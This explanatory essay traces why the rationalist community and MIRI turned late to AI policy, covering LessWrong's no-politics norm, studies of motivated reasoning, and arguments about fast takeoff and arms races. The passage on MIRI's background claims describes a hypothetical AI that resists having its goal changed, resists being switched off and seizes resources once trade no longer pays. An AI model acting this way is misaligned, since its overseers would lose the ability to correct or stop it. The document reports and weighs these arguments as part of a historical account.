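# Why the rationalist community came late to AI policy

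## The rationalists, their institute and the field of AI governance

The rationalists are a community of writers, programmers and researchers that grew up around the blog Overcoming Bias and the internet forum LessWrong. They try to reason more accurately, and many of them think advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. They argued this long before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, brought the argument to a wide public. But for more than a decade they focused on technical research and teaching good reasoning, and did little about laws, regulators or treaties. Their oldest AI organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now wants governments to ban building superintelligent machines.

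A common explanation for the delay is the forum's no-politics rule, a custom of keeping current party politics out of discussion. There are other explanations, and weighing them requires knowing something about who the rationalists were, what they feared, and which people close to the community did go into policy.

### An institute, a blog and a forum

The institute came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, the date given in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the point when self-improving machines would far surpass human abilities. MIRI's own history gives the founding goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. An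 early notice, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, describes a plan to build a "seed AI" in-house. This program would be able to understand and rewrite its own code, and the institute would teach it until it became the first mind beyond the human level. The institute was also beginning to press the idea of "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, on other AI projects, so its first audience for safety was the people who might build such a mind.

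Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would not share human values unless someone worked out how to give it those values. The institute moved most of its research to that problem. The name MIRI dates from 2013, but people now also use it for the earlier years.

According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky kept meeting people on SL4, his mailing list about future technology, who could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for changing one's mind. To apply it, you take the odds on a claim before new evidence and multiply them by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if a claim has odds of 1 to 4 and the new evidence is eight times likelier if it is true, the odds become 2 to 1. When the lessons failed, he withdrew to work on AI safety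 directly. He made less progress than he wanted and decided to train people who could help, which led him to blogging.

In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the errors that make people's beliefs inaccurate. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky's posts, known as the Sequences, are still LessWrong's core text. The site associates rationality with accurate beliefs and with decisions that advance one's goals. Its present staff work on it mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well.

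LessWrong was busiest from 2011 to 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. Then many core members stopped posting. Some turned to the growing community in the San Francisco Bay Area or to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and prominent writers left for their own blogs. By 2016 some people had declared the site dead. A team under Oliver Habryka took it over and rebuilt it in 2017, and activity recovered, according to LessWrong. Because of the earlier departures, "rationalist" has had a broader meaning than "LessWrong user" since about 2013, and the forum's rules did not automatically apply to everyone who had learned to reason there.

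### Why they feared superintelligence

A superintelligence, in the sense the community uses, is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The worry about it is older than the forum, and its plainest statement is MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), which breaks it into steps:

1. Humans have a general ability to solve problems, and it works even in fields their ancestors never met.
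2. Machines could come to have far more of this ability than any human.
3. If they do, their decisions will shape the future.
4. Such machines will not be good for humanity by default.

Each step has opponents. Hanson, Yudkowsky's old co-blogger, has argued for versions of the view that no general ability exists, only a collection of special-purpose modules, so computers will keep improving task by task without ever becoming "general". MIRI replied that humans readily master subjects for which evolution cannot have prepared them. For the second step, it argued that the genus Homo split off only 2.8 million years ago, too recently for anything extremely complicated to have evolved since, so engineers ought to be able to reproduce whatever separates people from chimpanzees. It also argued that nothing suggests the human brain is the best that physics allows, and that a simulated brain might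 run thousands of times faster than a living one.

MIRI thought the third step was the least certain of the four. A sceptic might object that a machine, however clever, would have to trade with people and fit into their economy. MIRI granted that this would be true at first: a program set to collect stamps would begin by earning money to buy them. But trade is worthwhile only while it yields more than taking what the other side has. A machine that did science faster than humans do could reach the point where taking yields more, and it would then have no reason to keep paying.

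The fourth step is the alarming one, and it does not require a machine that hates anyone. Suppose a program has the goal of a world without cancer. It predicts the result of each possible action and picks the action whose result best fits that goal. The most direct method it finds may involve experiments on kidnapped humans. Greater intelligence would not correct this. The program might understand that its makers object, but it would judge any proposed change to its goal by its current goal, and a change that meant curing less cancer would score badly. For the same reason, it would resist being switched off.

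MIRI's *The Problem*, a later version of the argument, adds a point about how companies now make AI. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. That leaves two separate difficulties, choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue and getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers the second more basic and compares training to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who crave junk food. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively.

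That figure is far more contested than the steps beneath it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objected that nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would win, or what the world will do in the meantime. AI developers can stop partway and run tests, which was not possible with evolution. They may also be able to use today's systems to make the next ones safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method tested on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that is strong enough. Much then depends on whether AI abilities improve suddenly or gradually, and Kraus is right that the book does not settle this. The objections weaken the case for near-certain doom but still leave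 a risk that most people would call intolerable.

MIRI drew different conclusions from these premises at different times. In 2015 it concluded that research needed support, because the world spent billions on making AI more capable and comparatively little on making it safe. *The Problem* uses very similar reasoning to argue for a worldwide ban. The belief that superintelligence might kill everyone is compatible with either programme, so it cannot by itself explain why the community spent so long on research alone.

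### Rationalists and effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good with given resources. It took its name in 2011, and its members direct money and careers towards global health, farmed animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects). EA has its own funders, conferences and forum, but it shares people, money and a liking for calculation with the rationalist community, and outsiders often treat the two as one.

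The rationalists and the "optimal philanthropy" community began as distinct groups that noticed each other. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) is a blog post from a charity evaluator whose followers kept asking whether to give to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The writer knew the subject only from the two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar, and took an interest partly because so many people there thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. A year later the institute listed the optimal philanthropy community among several it hoped to work with more closely because they tended to share many of its values, which shows that it still saw that community as a separate group.

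The overlap grew from there. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong; by 2020 that share had fallen to 8.2 percent. In 2016, when the two groups were in close contact, only 664 of 3,060 respondents to a survey of LessWrong users, a little over a fifth, called themselves effective altruists.

The rationalist and effective altruist communities shared funding more than they shared an identity. By July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

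The careers of two MIRI directors spanned both the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute from 2011 to 2015 and improved its relations with effective altruists. He then went to work for Open Philanthropy, where he later led grant-making on AI governance. In June 2015, in his second week as Muehlhauser's successor, Soares offered to spend an afternoon answering questions on the effective altruists' forum about MIRI's technical problems and his own habits of self-improvement, a combination typical of rationalists. Yudkowsky, by contrast, built his following through LessWrong and belongs mainly to the rationalist side.

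Whether "the rationalists" were absent from policy depends a good deal on whether one counts Muehlhauser among them. If the term covers everyone whom LessWrong or MIRI formed, some rationalists were funding policy research years before 2022; if it covers only the forum and the institute as organisations, they were absent for a long time. The narrower sense is more useful for testing the no-politics rule, because a forum's custom should most strongly affect the forum itself and the institute closest to it. However, people who wanted to do policy may simply have left for organisations that did it, which would make the remaining community look more averse to politics than its members had been.

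### The vocabulary of AI policy

*Alignment research* is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that human raters will score highly. Raters like flattery, so the chatbots learn to flatter. A researcher who looks for a training method that avoids this is doing alignment research.

*AI governance* is the study and practice of the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how AI is built and used. One example would be a law requiring owners of large computing centres to register their AI chips and admit inspectors. In an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, discusses chip tracking, inspections, limits on training and an agreement between the United States and China. AI governance and technical safety research developed separately, but they depend on each other,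 since a safe training method doesn't protect people if a careless competitor is allowed to ignore it.

*Frontier training* means training the most capable general AI models of the day, such as the months-long run that produces a leading company's next flagship model. Training a hospital's program to read X-rays is not frontier training, however good the program is, because it does only one job.

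Regulators need a measure to tell such cases apart, and the usual candidate is the amount of arithmetic used in training. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per adjustable number in the model for each word, or fragment of a word, that it learns from. A model with 500 billion adjustable numbers that learns from ten trillion words needs about 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover this model, but one of 10²⁶ would not.

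The *Overton window*, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that a person can propose in public without being dismissed. In 1960, a politician who called for a ban on smoking in every pub would have been outside it, but Ireland enacted such a ban in 2004. MIRI applies this reasoning to its own demands. It proposes that governments first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means of halting frontier AI projects quickly, partly because it hopes this will win wider support in the near term than a full ban.

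### From 2007 to 2026

- **February 2007:** Yudkowsky publishes *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which advises against drawing examples from current politics.
- **February 2009:** LessWrong opens.
- **2018–2019:** The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) starts at Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington.
- **2020:** MIRI's leaders lose confidence that alignment research will succeed in time.
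- **April 2022:** Yudkowsky declares survival "unattainable" in a post ostensibly written as an April Fool's joke.
- **2023–2024:** MIRI turns towards the public and policymakers, and starts a programme on technical AI governance.
- **2025:** MIRI drafts an international agreement against superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book.
- **January 2026:** A LessWrong contributor posts *What Washington Says About AGI*, with a link back to the 2007 essay.

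About fifteen years passed between the essay and the community's turn to governments. Why did the community stay out of policy for so long, and what were the consequences?

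## The rule against political argument and how it was applied

The no-politics rule goes back to a short essay, *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which Yudkowsky published on 18 February 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. He wrote it as advice on choosing examples when writing about reasoning, and the forum's members later turned it into a stricter rule.

### The argument of 2007

Yudkowsky starts from evolution. Among our distant ancestors, he writes, politics affected sex, wealth, allies and reputation, and the side a person took in an argument could get them killed or let them kill a rival. He thinks people still act on instincts from that time when they argue about the minimum wage with someone who will never harm them.

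The best-known line of the essay, "Arguments are soldiers", follows from this. Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like stabbing their own troops in the back. Suppose an economist who favours a higher minimum wage notices a poor sample in a study that supports her side. She would point this out if she were refereeing the paper for a journal, but in a political quarrel she is tempted to keep quiet, and then nobody learns about the sample. Yudkowsky calls the two sides Blue and Green, after the chariot-racing factions of the ancient world, to avoid naming real parties.

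Yudkowsky's example of the damage is a stock puzzle from artificial intelligence, used to teach nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Students are told that all Quakers are pacifists, that no Republicans are, and that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and are asked whether Nixon was a pacifist. A penguin, which is a bird but can't fly, would make much the same point. Yudkowsky suspects that the puzzle's inventor couldn't resist a dig at the other side, and that it distracted the class and made some Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

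So he advises writers making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics where possible. If the point is about politics, they can use Louis XVI and the French Revolution as an example.

Yudkowsky called politics an important domain in which individuals should apply their rationality, and said he was not asking anyone to be apolitical. He would even let writers discuss a live political subject, the attempts to ban evolution from school curricula. But they should not blame the whole Republican Party, because Republican readers might think a few rogues were responsible. He added that this held whether or not the party really was at fault. This is a real drawback, since it asks writers to hold back something that may be true to stay on good terms with readers.

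In the essay's strictest sentence, Yudkowsky calls politics "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, or discuss rationality" unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. No group of people meets that condition, so a reader who took the sentence literally would never discuss politics with anyone. The later custom was stricter than the essay as a whole, but its supporters could partly justify it by that sentence.

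### Does politics make people reason worse?

Yudkowsky gave no evidence for the evolutionary premise, which he thought obvious. When members reposted the essay in 2011, as *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*, one reader asked for citations for the premise. Another had come to rationality through politics, by way of Ayn Rand and economics blogs, which does not fit easily with the idea that politics is a terrible place to learn.

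The evolutionary story is hard to test, but psychologists can test whether people reason worse about political questions than about others. The best-known attempt is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, which circulated from 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. They gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy (the ability to reason with numbers), then asked them to interpret a small table of results.

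Some participants saw the table presented as a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse; among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since about 75 percent of users improved, against about 84 percent of non-users, but a reader who notices only the large number 223 may think it works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers also swapped the column labels for half of each group, so that the correct answer was that the cream or the ban worked in one version and didn't in the other.

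Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, but politics interfered when the problem was about a gun ban. Participants with low numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their political outlook than when it didn't. For those with high numeracy, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people were using their skill selectively, accepting the tempting wrong answer when they liked it and doing the arithmetic when they didn't.

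If this is right, the best reasoners on a forum full of programmers would be the most divided. Later studies give less reason to believe it. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), again found that people favoured interpretations of data that suited their politics, but the gap did not grow with numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020), asked 746 people about immigration and also found bias without greater polarisation among the numerate. For *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake* (2022), Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues gave 1,015 adults in Sweden figures on refugees and crime, and the more numerate participants were less biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported their result in the title of a 2023 paper, *No association between numerical ability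 and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

There is therefore decent support for the modest version of Yudkowsky's premise, that many people misread numbers that conflict with their politics. Even this may not show bias, since someone with good grounds for an opinion may sensibly look twice at a table that contradicts it. The claim that cleverer people are more prone to this has not held up well. These experiments also tested people answering alone, while the custom on LessWrong concerned arguments in a group. Members' views about group arguments rested mostly on their experience of LessWrong and other forums.

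### How advice became a custom

When LessWrong opened, *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) set no rule about politics. It did list the 2007 essay first among its sample posts, so the essay was among the first things a newcomer might read.

Members enforced the custom mainly by voting. In the forum's early years, each vote on a post in the main area changed its author's score by ten points, and publishing there required at least twenty. A newcomer with 25 points whose post about an election got one more downvote than upvotes would drop to 15 and be unable to post there again until the score recovered. One member complained in *Politics is a fact of life* that people downvoted anything with a political subtext and replied that politics is the mind-killer. The member thought this meant rationalists would never learn to be rational about a big part of life.

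LessWrong's wiki also recorded the custom in *Mind-Killer*, an entry which Vladimir Nesov created. An early version said that the site "does not concern itself with" particular political disputes because settling them takes virtues well beyond rationality. It also called political deliberation an open problem for the site. An editor later softened the wording, and the entry now says "tries to avoid". It also warns that politically motivated people may come to the forum looking for recruits.

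By January 2012 some members thought the custom had gone too far. In *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer*, thomblake (2012) pointed out that Yudkowsky had only warned against political examples in discussions of other things. thomblake argued that members had let this "creep" into a norm against political speech, and that people should be able to make a political point about rationality without being downvoted just for the subject. He suggested a separate thread for other political discussion.

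Most of the early replies defended the custom. Raemon, later one of the forum's moderators, called it one of the best things about LessWrong and told anyone who expected to start a useful political discussion that they were probably wrong. Another member predicted that a separate thread would not contain the damage, because readers would learn there who was Blue and who was Green and then vote accordingly on every other subject. A third agreed that the essay had never been meant as policy but supported the stricter norm anyway. That is the stronger argument, since a custom can be useful whatever its author intended.

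The sharpest exchange in the thread was about how political work affects the people who do it. One member imagined a Roman crowd that takes the flight of some birds as a sign that Jupiter no longer wants heretics thrown to the lions. Someone who wants the heretics to live will not explain to the crowd that omens are nonsense. The member argued that backing a bad argument can therefore be sensible in politics. Someone replied that this was true but dangerous, because people who defend their allies' false claims for tactical reasons may come to believe them. That worry applies to lobbyists at least as much as to people posting on a forum.

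### "Hard mode"

Two years later, in *Politics is hard mode*, Rob Bensinger (2014) objected to the slogan more than to the custom. He proposed calling politics "hard mode", after a video game's most difficult setting. He argued that difficulty comes in degrees and differs from person to person, while "mind-killed" sounds like an insult. He added that people are quicker to see that fault in others than in themselves. He was not trying to get more people to talk about politics.

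Bensinger quoted Miri Mogilevsky, who had seen the slogan used as a put-down in comment threads before she read the essay. She argued that if people may apply reason to politics only as individuals, they lose the help of those best placed to catch their mistakes. Bensinger added that a ban would be unfair because people tend to see the status quo as neutral and objections to it as political, so the ban falls mostly on those who object. For example, a woman who describes being made to feel unsafe at a meet-up might have her story treated as politics because it is about gender.

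The main opposing reply came from Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He thought "hard mode" sounded like a dare. He wrote that driving with closed eyes is also hard mode, but a driver who hits a tree at least discovers the mistake, while someone whose judgement politics has ruined can go through life believing that everyone else is wrong. He also reported that in 2014 his blog posts on race and gender had a median of about 8,000 page views, and his most controversial rants about 16,000, around five times as many as his posts on rationality. He expected politics to take over LessWrong as soon as members relaxed the taboo.

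Bensinger thought the greater danger was that the forum would look arrogant and drive off people with the connections and skills to handle a political dispute. Alexander replied that he would look for such skills in business managers or sports captains before people who argue about abortion. His figures are good evidence that controversy attracts people and so could push out other subjects, but they don't show that those people reason badly. Bensinger's concern mattered less in 2014 than it did later, when rationalists needed officials to listen to them.

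### What a member could post

The team that rebuilt the site in 2017 wrote the custom down in LessWrong's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines*. The moderators, including Bensinger, put "hot-button political issues" on a list of things to keep to a minimum, along with gossip about the community and subjects that would be stale in a few weeks. They banned threats, harassment and spam in a separate list. Their reasons for limiting politics were mostly practical. Political subjects spread fast and crowd out others, plenty of people already discuss them elsewhere, and they often come up because of a passing news story.

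The guidelines covered only the front page. Each member had a personal blog on the site, where they could write about almost anything. The homepage did not show these posts by default, but readers could choose to see them or subscribe to an author. This let the moderators keep political posts away from newcomers without deleting them.

They tightened this arrangement for the 2020 American presidential election. That January, LessWrong's *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* warned that the site might hide posts about the election from the homepage, the feed of recent discussion and the page listing all posts. The moderators feared that talking politics would harm discussion and gradually change the membership. If people who cared mostly about rationality and a little about politics started discussing politics, they would attract people who cared about it somewhat more, who would attract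 others in turn. Members who disliked politics or feared for their reputations would leave.

The moderators admitted in the notice that the norm had become "a bit more expansive" than the essay. Commenters who had been there disagreed about how strict it had been. One recalled "basically just a ban" at the previous election, before personal blogs existed. Another remembered people voluntarily following an unwritten norm rather than a hard ban, and pointed to election discussions in the archives. The second commenter already regretted not having learned more about politics earlier.

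For example, a member asked a politically charged question connected with current media coverage, and a moderator promoted it to the front page. Raemon moved it back to the member's personal blog and explained that the moderators disagreed. Two of them, Oliver Habryka and Ruby Bloom, leaned towards allowing political subjects on the front page if they were timeless, meaning that they would still matter in a decade. Raemon thought avoiding politics was important enough to remain a separate test. He told the member that the question was reasonable and fine to post on the personal blog, but he thought newcomers who found it on the front page had made the discussion worse.

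Moderators also made exceptions. In the winter of 2020 they allowed Zvi Mowshowitz's regular Covid-19 updates on the front page because they considered the news important and urgent, even though he attacked politicians by name. *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (Raemon, 2021) summed up the later practice: members should read a set of essays before discussing politics, and be extra careful and charitable when they did. Posts driven by the news would get little visibility, and people who had joined to argue about a current dispute should start with another topic.

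Members could nearly always publish political posts, but votes still mattered a good deal, and members could not count on an audience. In June 2022 one member asked in a post title whether anyone could post about abortion policy "without getting super downvoted". Yet a post from the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 has 174 points, more than most of the posts that link to the 2007 essay.

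### What members meant by "politics"

Much of the disagreement came from the word "politics". In a Facebook discussion that Bensinger quoted in his post, Yudkowsky wrote that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been closer to what he meant. Several members understood him this way from the start. They thought the danger was loyalty to a party or a nation, and saw no harm in discussing political principles, which members of the forum did often and usually politely.

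In the discussion of *Politics is a fact of life*, one member distinguished policy analysis from political news. This member compared the news to a diet of science journalism without textbooks and blamed the mind-killing on election races and bad opinion polls, but would not automatically downvote a serious analysis of policy, such as an examination of a study by RAND, the American research institute. Another member, in *What topics are appropriate for LessWrong*, remembered the forum's most heated political arguments as being about radical feminism, fat acceptance, the treatment of women in nerd culture and pick-up artistry, and was surprised that none had been about economics. If that memory is accurate, the subjects closest to ordinary policy work were among the safest to discuss.

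Some members wanted a broader rule. In the 2012 thread, a member who had no wish to debate Barack Obama's latest speech complained that a vocal part of the forum also wanted to exclude democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries. A writer who wanted to avoid trouble had reason not to write about any of these subjects.

Members also used "politics" to mean the pursuit of power. One found it odd that people who discussed how a friendly superintelligence should run the world expected never to reach a political controversy. The member argued that every politician in office would lose income and status to such a machine, and that any method of combining everyone's values would need something like a vote. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later blamed the essay for weakening the community's thinking about power. But another member had already insisted that the slogan was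 meant only to keep displays of tribal loyalty out of discussion, not to stop rationalists with political talent from becoming politicians.

In his Facebook comment, Yudkowsky also gave a reason for avoiding national politics that was unrelated to its effect on people's thinking. He cited Hanson's advice to "tug the rope sideways". One more person pulling for either party makes almost no difference, and the other side pulls back. Someone who pulls sideways, by working on a question neither party has taken up, meets much less resistance. By this reasoning, debating abortion is a poor use of time, but working on the regulation of advanced AI should have been a promising one, because neither American party then had a settled position on it.

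One defender of the taboo, replying to thomblake in 2012, wrote that the forum could discuss politics if it really needed to, for example if Congress were considering a bill to regulate research on friendly AI. The defender's next examples were Obama using LessWrong's ideas against the Republicans in a State of the Union speech, and Vladimir Putin promising to make cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, compulsory for all Russians.

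## Why work on government policy looked hopeless or harmful

A rationalist could have decided against working on government policy because they expected laws on AI to come too late, achieve nothing or make matters worse. These reasons were separate from the no-politics rule and from some people's fear that advocacy would corrupt the advocates.

### Machines faster than legislatures

One argument was that AI could improve too quickly for governments to respond. An AI that is good at AI research can improve its own design, and the improved version can do the next round better. Rationalists call this recursive self-improvement, and they call a rapid jump from roughly human ability to superintelligence a fast takeoff. Suppose a program doubles its research speed with each redesign, and the first redesign takes a year. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of redesigns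 would fit within two years. A government that starts writing a law when it sees this happening, and needs three years to pass it, will finish too late.

The sum assumes that every redesign takes the same amount of work. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every redesign takes a year. In 2013 a commenter made much the same point under *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions put together by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. The commenter wrote that self-improvement does not automatically produce a god if each added point of intelligence is harder to get than the last, and expected AI to develop as aeroplanes did, with many years of slow and unreliable machines. Muehlhauser also quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought people would see human-level AI coming, perhaps years ahead, and that governments would be studying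 it by then. A fast takeoff would not undo laws that governments had already passed, so the argument also depends on governments doing nothing until they see the danger.

MIRI originally planned to build the first superintelligence itself, which left little for governments to do. Even if governments were too slow, a small group of clever people might work out how to give a superintelligence good goals and finish before anyone less careful did. They could then use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, without needing a law or treaty. A commenter looking back in *Our current big stupid* (2024), a LessWrong post about the community's neglect of policy, described the view that solving friendly AI would solve humanity's other collective problems too, even without the world's cooperation. In 2009 someone asked Yudkowsky what political system would make a crowd of competing AIs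 safer than one properly designed AI. He answered that none would, and that the question was like asking how to move your legs to walk faster than a jet plane.

The team has to build the AI before anyone else does, as well as get it right. The commenter who described the plan also admitted that alignment had turned out harder than people first thought, and making AI more capable easier. A small team in that position badly needs more time, and a law is one way to get it. Another commenter replied that policy only ever brings a short delay and someone will build the AI eventually, so improving the outcome when they do matters far more. But if the research isn't ready by then, the length of the delay may decide the outcome.

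### MIRI's inquiries of 2013

In 2013 MIRI tried to find out whether it was right to expect so little of governments. Muehlhauser's *Will the world’s elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) asked LessWrong's readers whether the people in charge would manage without special efforts of the kind Yudkowsky thought necessary. Muehlhauser's reasons for concern included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, all of which he thought elites had handled badly. He also set out a case for hope, whose outline he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, though he did not endorse it himself:

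1. If visible signs precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids.
2. Visible signs probably will precede it, because performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly.
3. If elites take safety measures, they will handle the arrival of AI well, partly because early AIs can help to make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser was not much comforted, because he thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning and that their safety measures would probably be inadequate. He also put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10 percent. Signs could still be likely at that figure, so his pessimism depended mostly on how he expected elites to behave.

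By June his answer to his own question was "probably not". The opinions he collected in *Elites and AI* leaned the same way, though he warned that the sample was not representative. The philosopher Ken Taylor expected humanity to make a mess of AI because it makes a mess of everything. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, was more hopeful, and pointed out that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. One commenter noticed that hardly anyone quoted seemed to have met a politician, and wondered how hard it would be for a few LessWrong users to get jobs in a suitable government department. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had met some politicians, described them as thoughtful and well-meaning people who spent 90 percent of their effort on beating the other party.

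MIRI then asked Sinick, one of the optimists, to study how policymakers had handled comparable dangers, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, MIRI's summary, appeared in September 2013. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad problem-solving ability of a human. Sinick and Muehlhauser looked for cases that shared six features with AGI: the threat might arrive at an unpredictable time; the world would have little experience of it; dealing with it might take global coordination; it might also take a lot of careful work in advance; policymakers would have strong personal reasons to get it right; and the result would affect everyone.

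Climate change was a poor match for AI because Sinick expected most of the harm to fall on poor people in poor countries, which gives policymakers less reason to fear for themselves. Solar storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, were too small a danger, since even the highest estimate put their cost at $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. Countries around the world cooperated to eradicate smallpox, but only after people had known the disease for thousands of years.

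The financial crisis was a closer match. Sinick relied on one book about it, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The crisis hurt most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, who still failed to prevent it. Senior officials ignored warnings about excessive borrowing from Brooksley Born, a regulator, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick thought people who considered the danger from AI small might likewise leave it to someone else. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would cope.

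Sinick looked only briefly at the remaining cases. He thought the Cuban missile crisis counted against the leaders who had let it happen if it had even a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Governments' surprisingly fast response to the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons (chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans) were destroying the ozone layer might count in their favour, but he had summarised only the first 100 pages of a book on it. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Muehlhauser went on posting relevant passages from audiobooks, including histories of the atomic bomb and the CIA, and described this as collecting material without analysing it.

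These findings make at most a weak case against governments. The clearest one was modest and came from a single book, and Sinick barely examined the most encouraging precedent. MIRI's leaders may still have been right to be pessimistic, but their pessimism did not come from this study.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argued against counting on an early scare to make slow governments act in time. MIRI announced the essay to its supporters in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when they were coughing. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when seated with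 two actors pretending not to care. Students looked round to see whether anyone else was worried, saw calm faces and tried to look calm themselves.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of a fire, but it doesn't create that shared knowledge. Yudkowsky thought AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but none that would work like a fire alarm.

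Yudkowsky's main reason was that experts are bad at predicting breakthroughs, even their own. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to build the first aeroplane. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers, who together gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation within 121 years. When some of them were asked about every task instead, the figure fell to 44 years. If a change of wording can move their forecasts by 77 years, researchers are unlikely to agree on when to become alarmed.

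Yudkowsky added what he called the law of continued failure. If a country is careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords, he wrote, it will not become competent after thieves expose a hundred million of them. By the same reasoning, authorities who dismiss AI risk today would respond badly to the next shock too.

He was writing for people who wanted to put off alignment research, and he advised them to start at once. By itself, the lack of an alarm supports early policy work for the same reason. It becomes a reason to give up on governments only when combined with the law of continued failure, which is the weakest part of the essay. Governments do sometimes learn from disasters. Britain's Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, less than four years after a smog killed thousands of people in London.

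The narrower prediction has proved more accurate. Yudkowsky expected that close to the end, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how near the danger is. But many people became alarmed without a sign that everyone accepted, and politicians can act with far less than unanimous agreement.

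### Waking a government

Some people worried that governments would take AI very seriously and try to build it first. In his book *Singularity Rising*, which Muehlhauser quoted in *Elites and AI*, the economist James Miller imagined that the American and Chinese militaries both want a superhuman AI, and that each can work slowly and safely or fast and dangerously. Some invented numbers show how this could become a trap:

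| United States | China | Disaster | US wins | China wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Fast | Slow | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Slow | Fast | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Suppose the United States cares only about winning. Going fast raises its chance of winning from 45 to 56 percent if China goes slowly, and from 14 to 25 percent if China goes fast. So the United States goes fast whatever China does, and China reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ends up with a 25 percent chance of winning when each would have a 45 percent chance if both went slowly.

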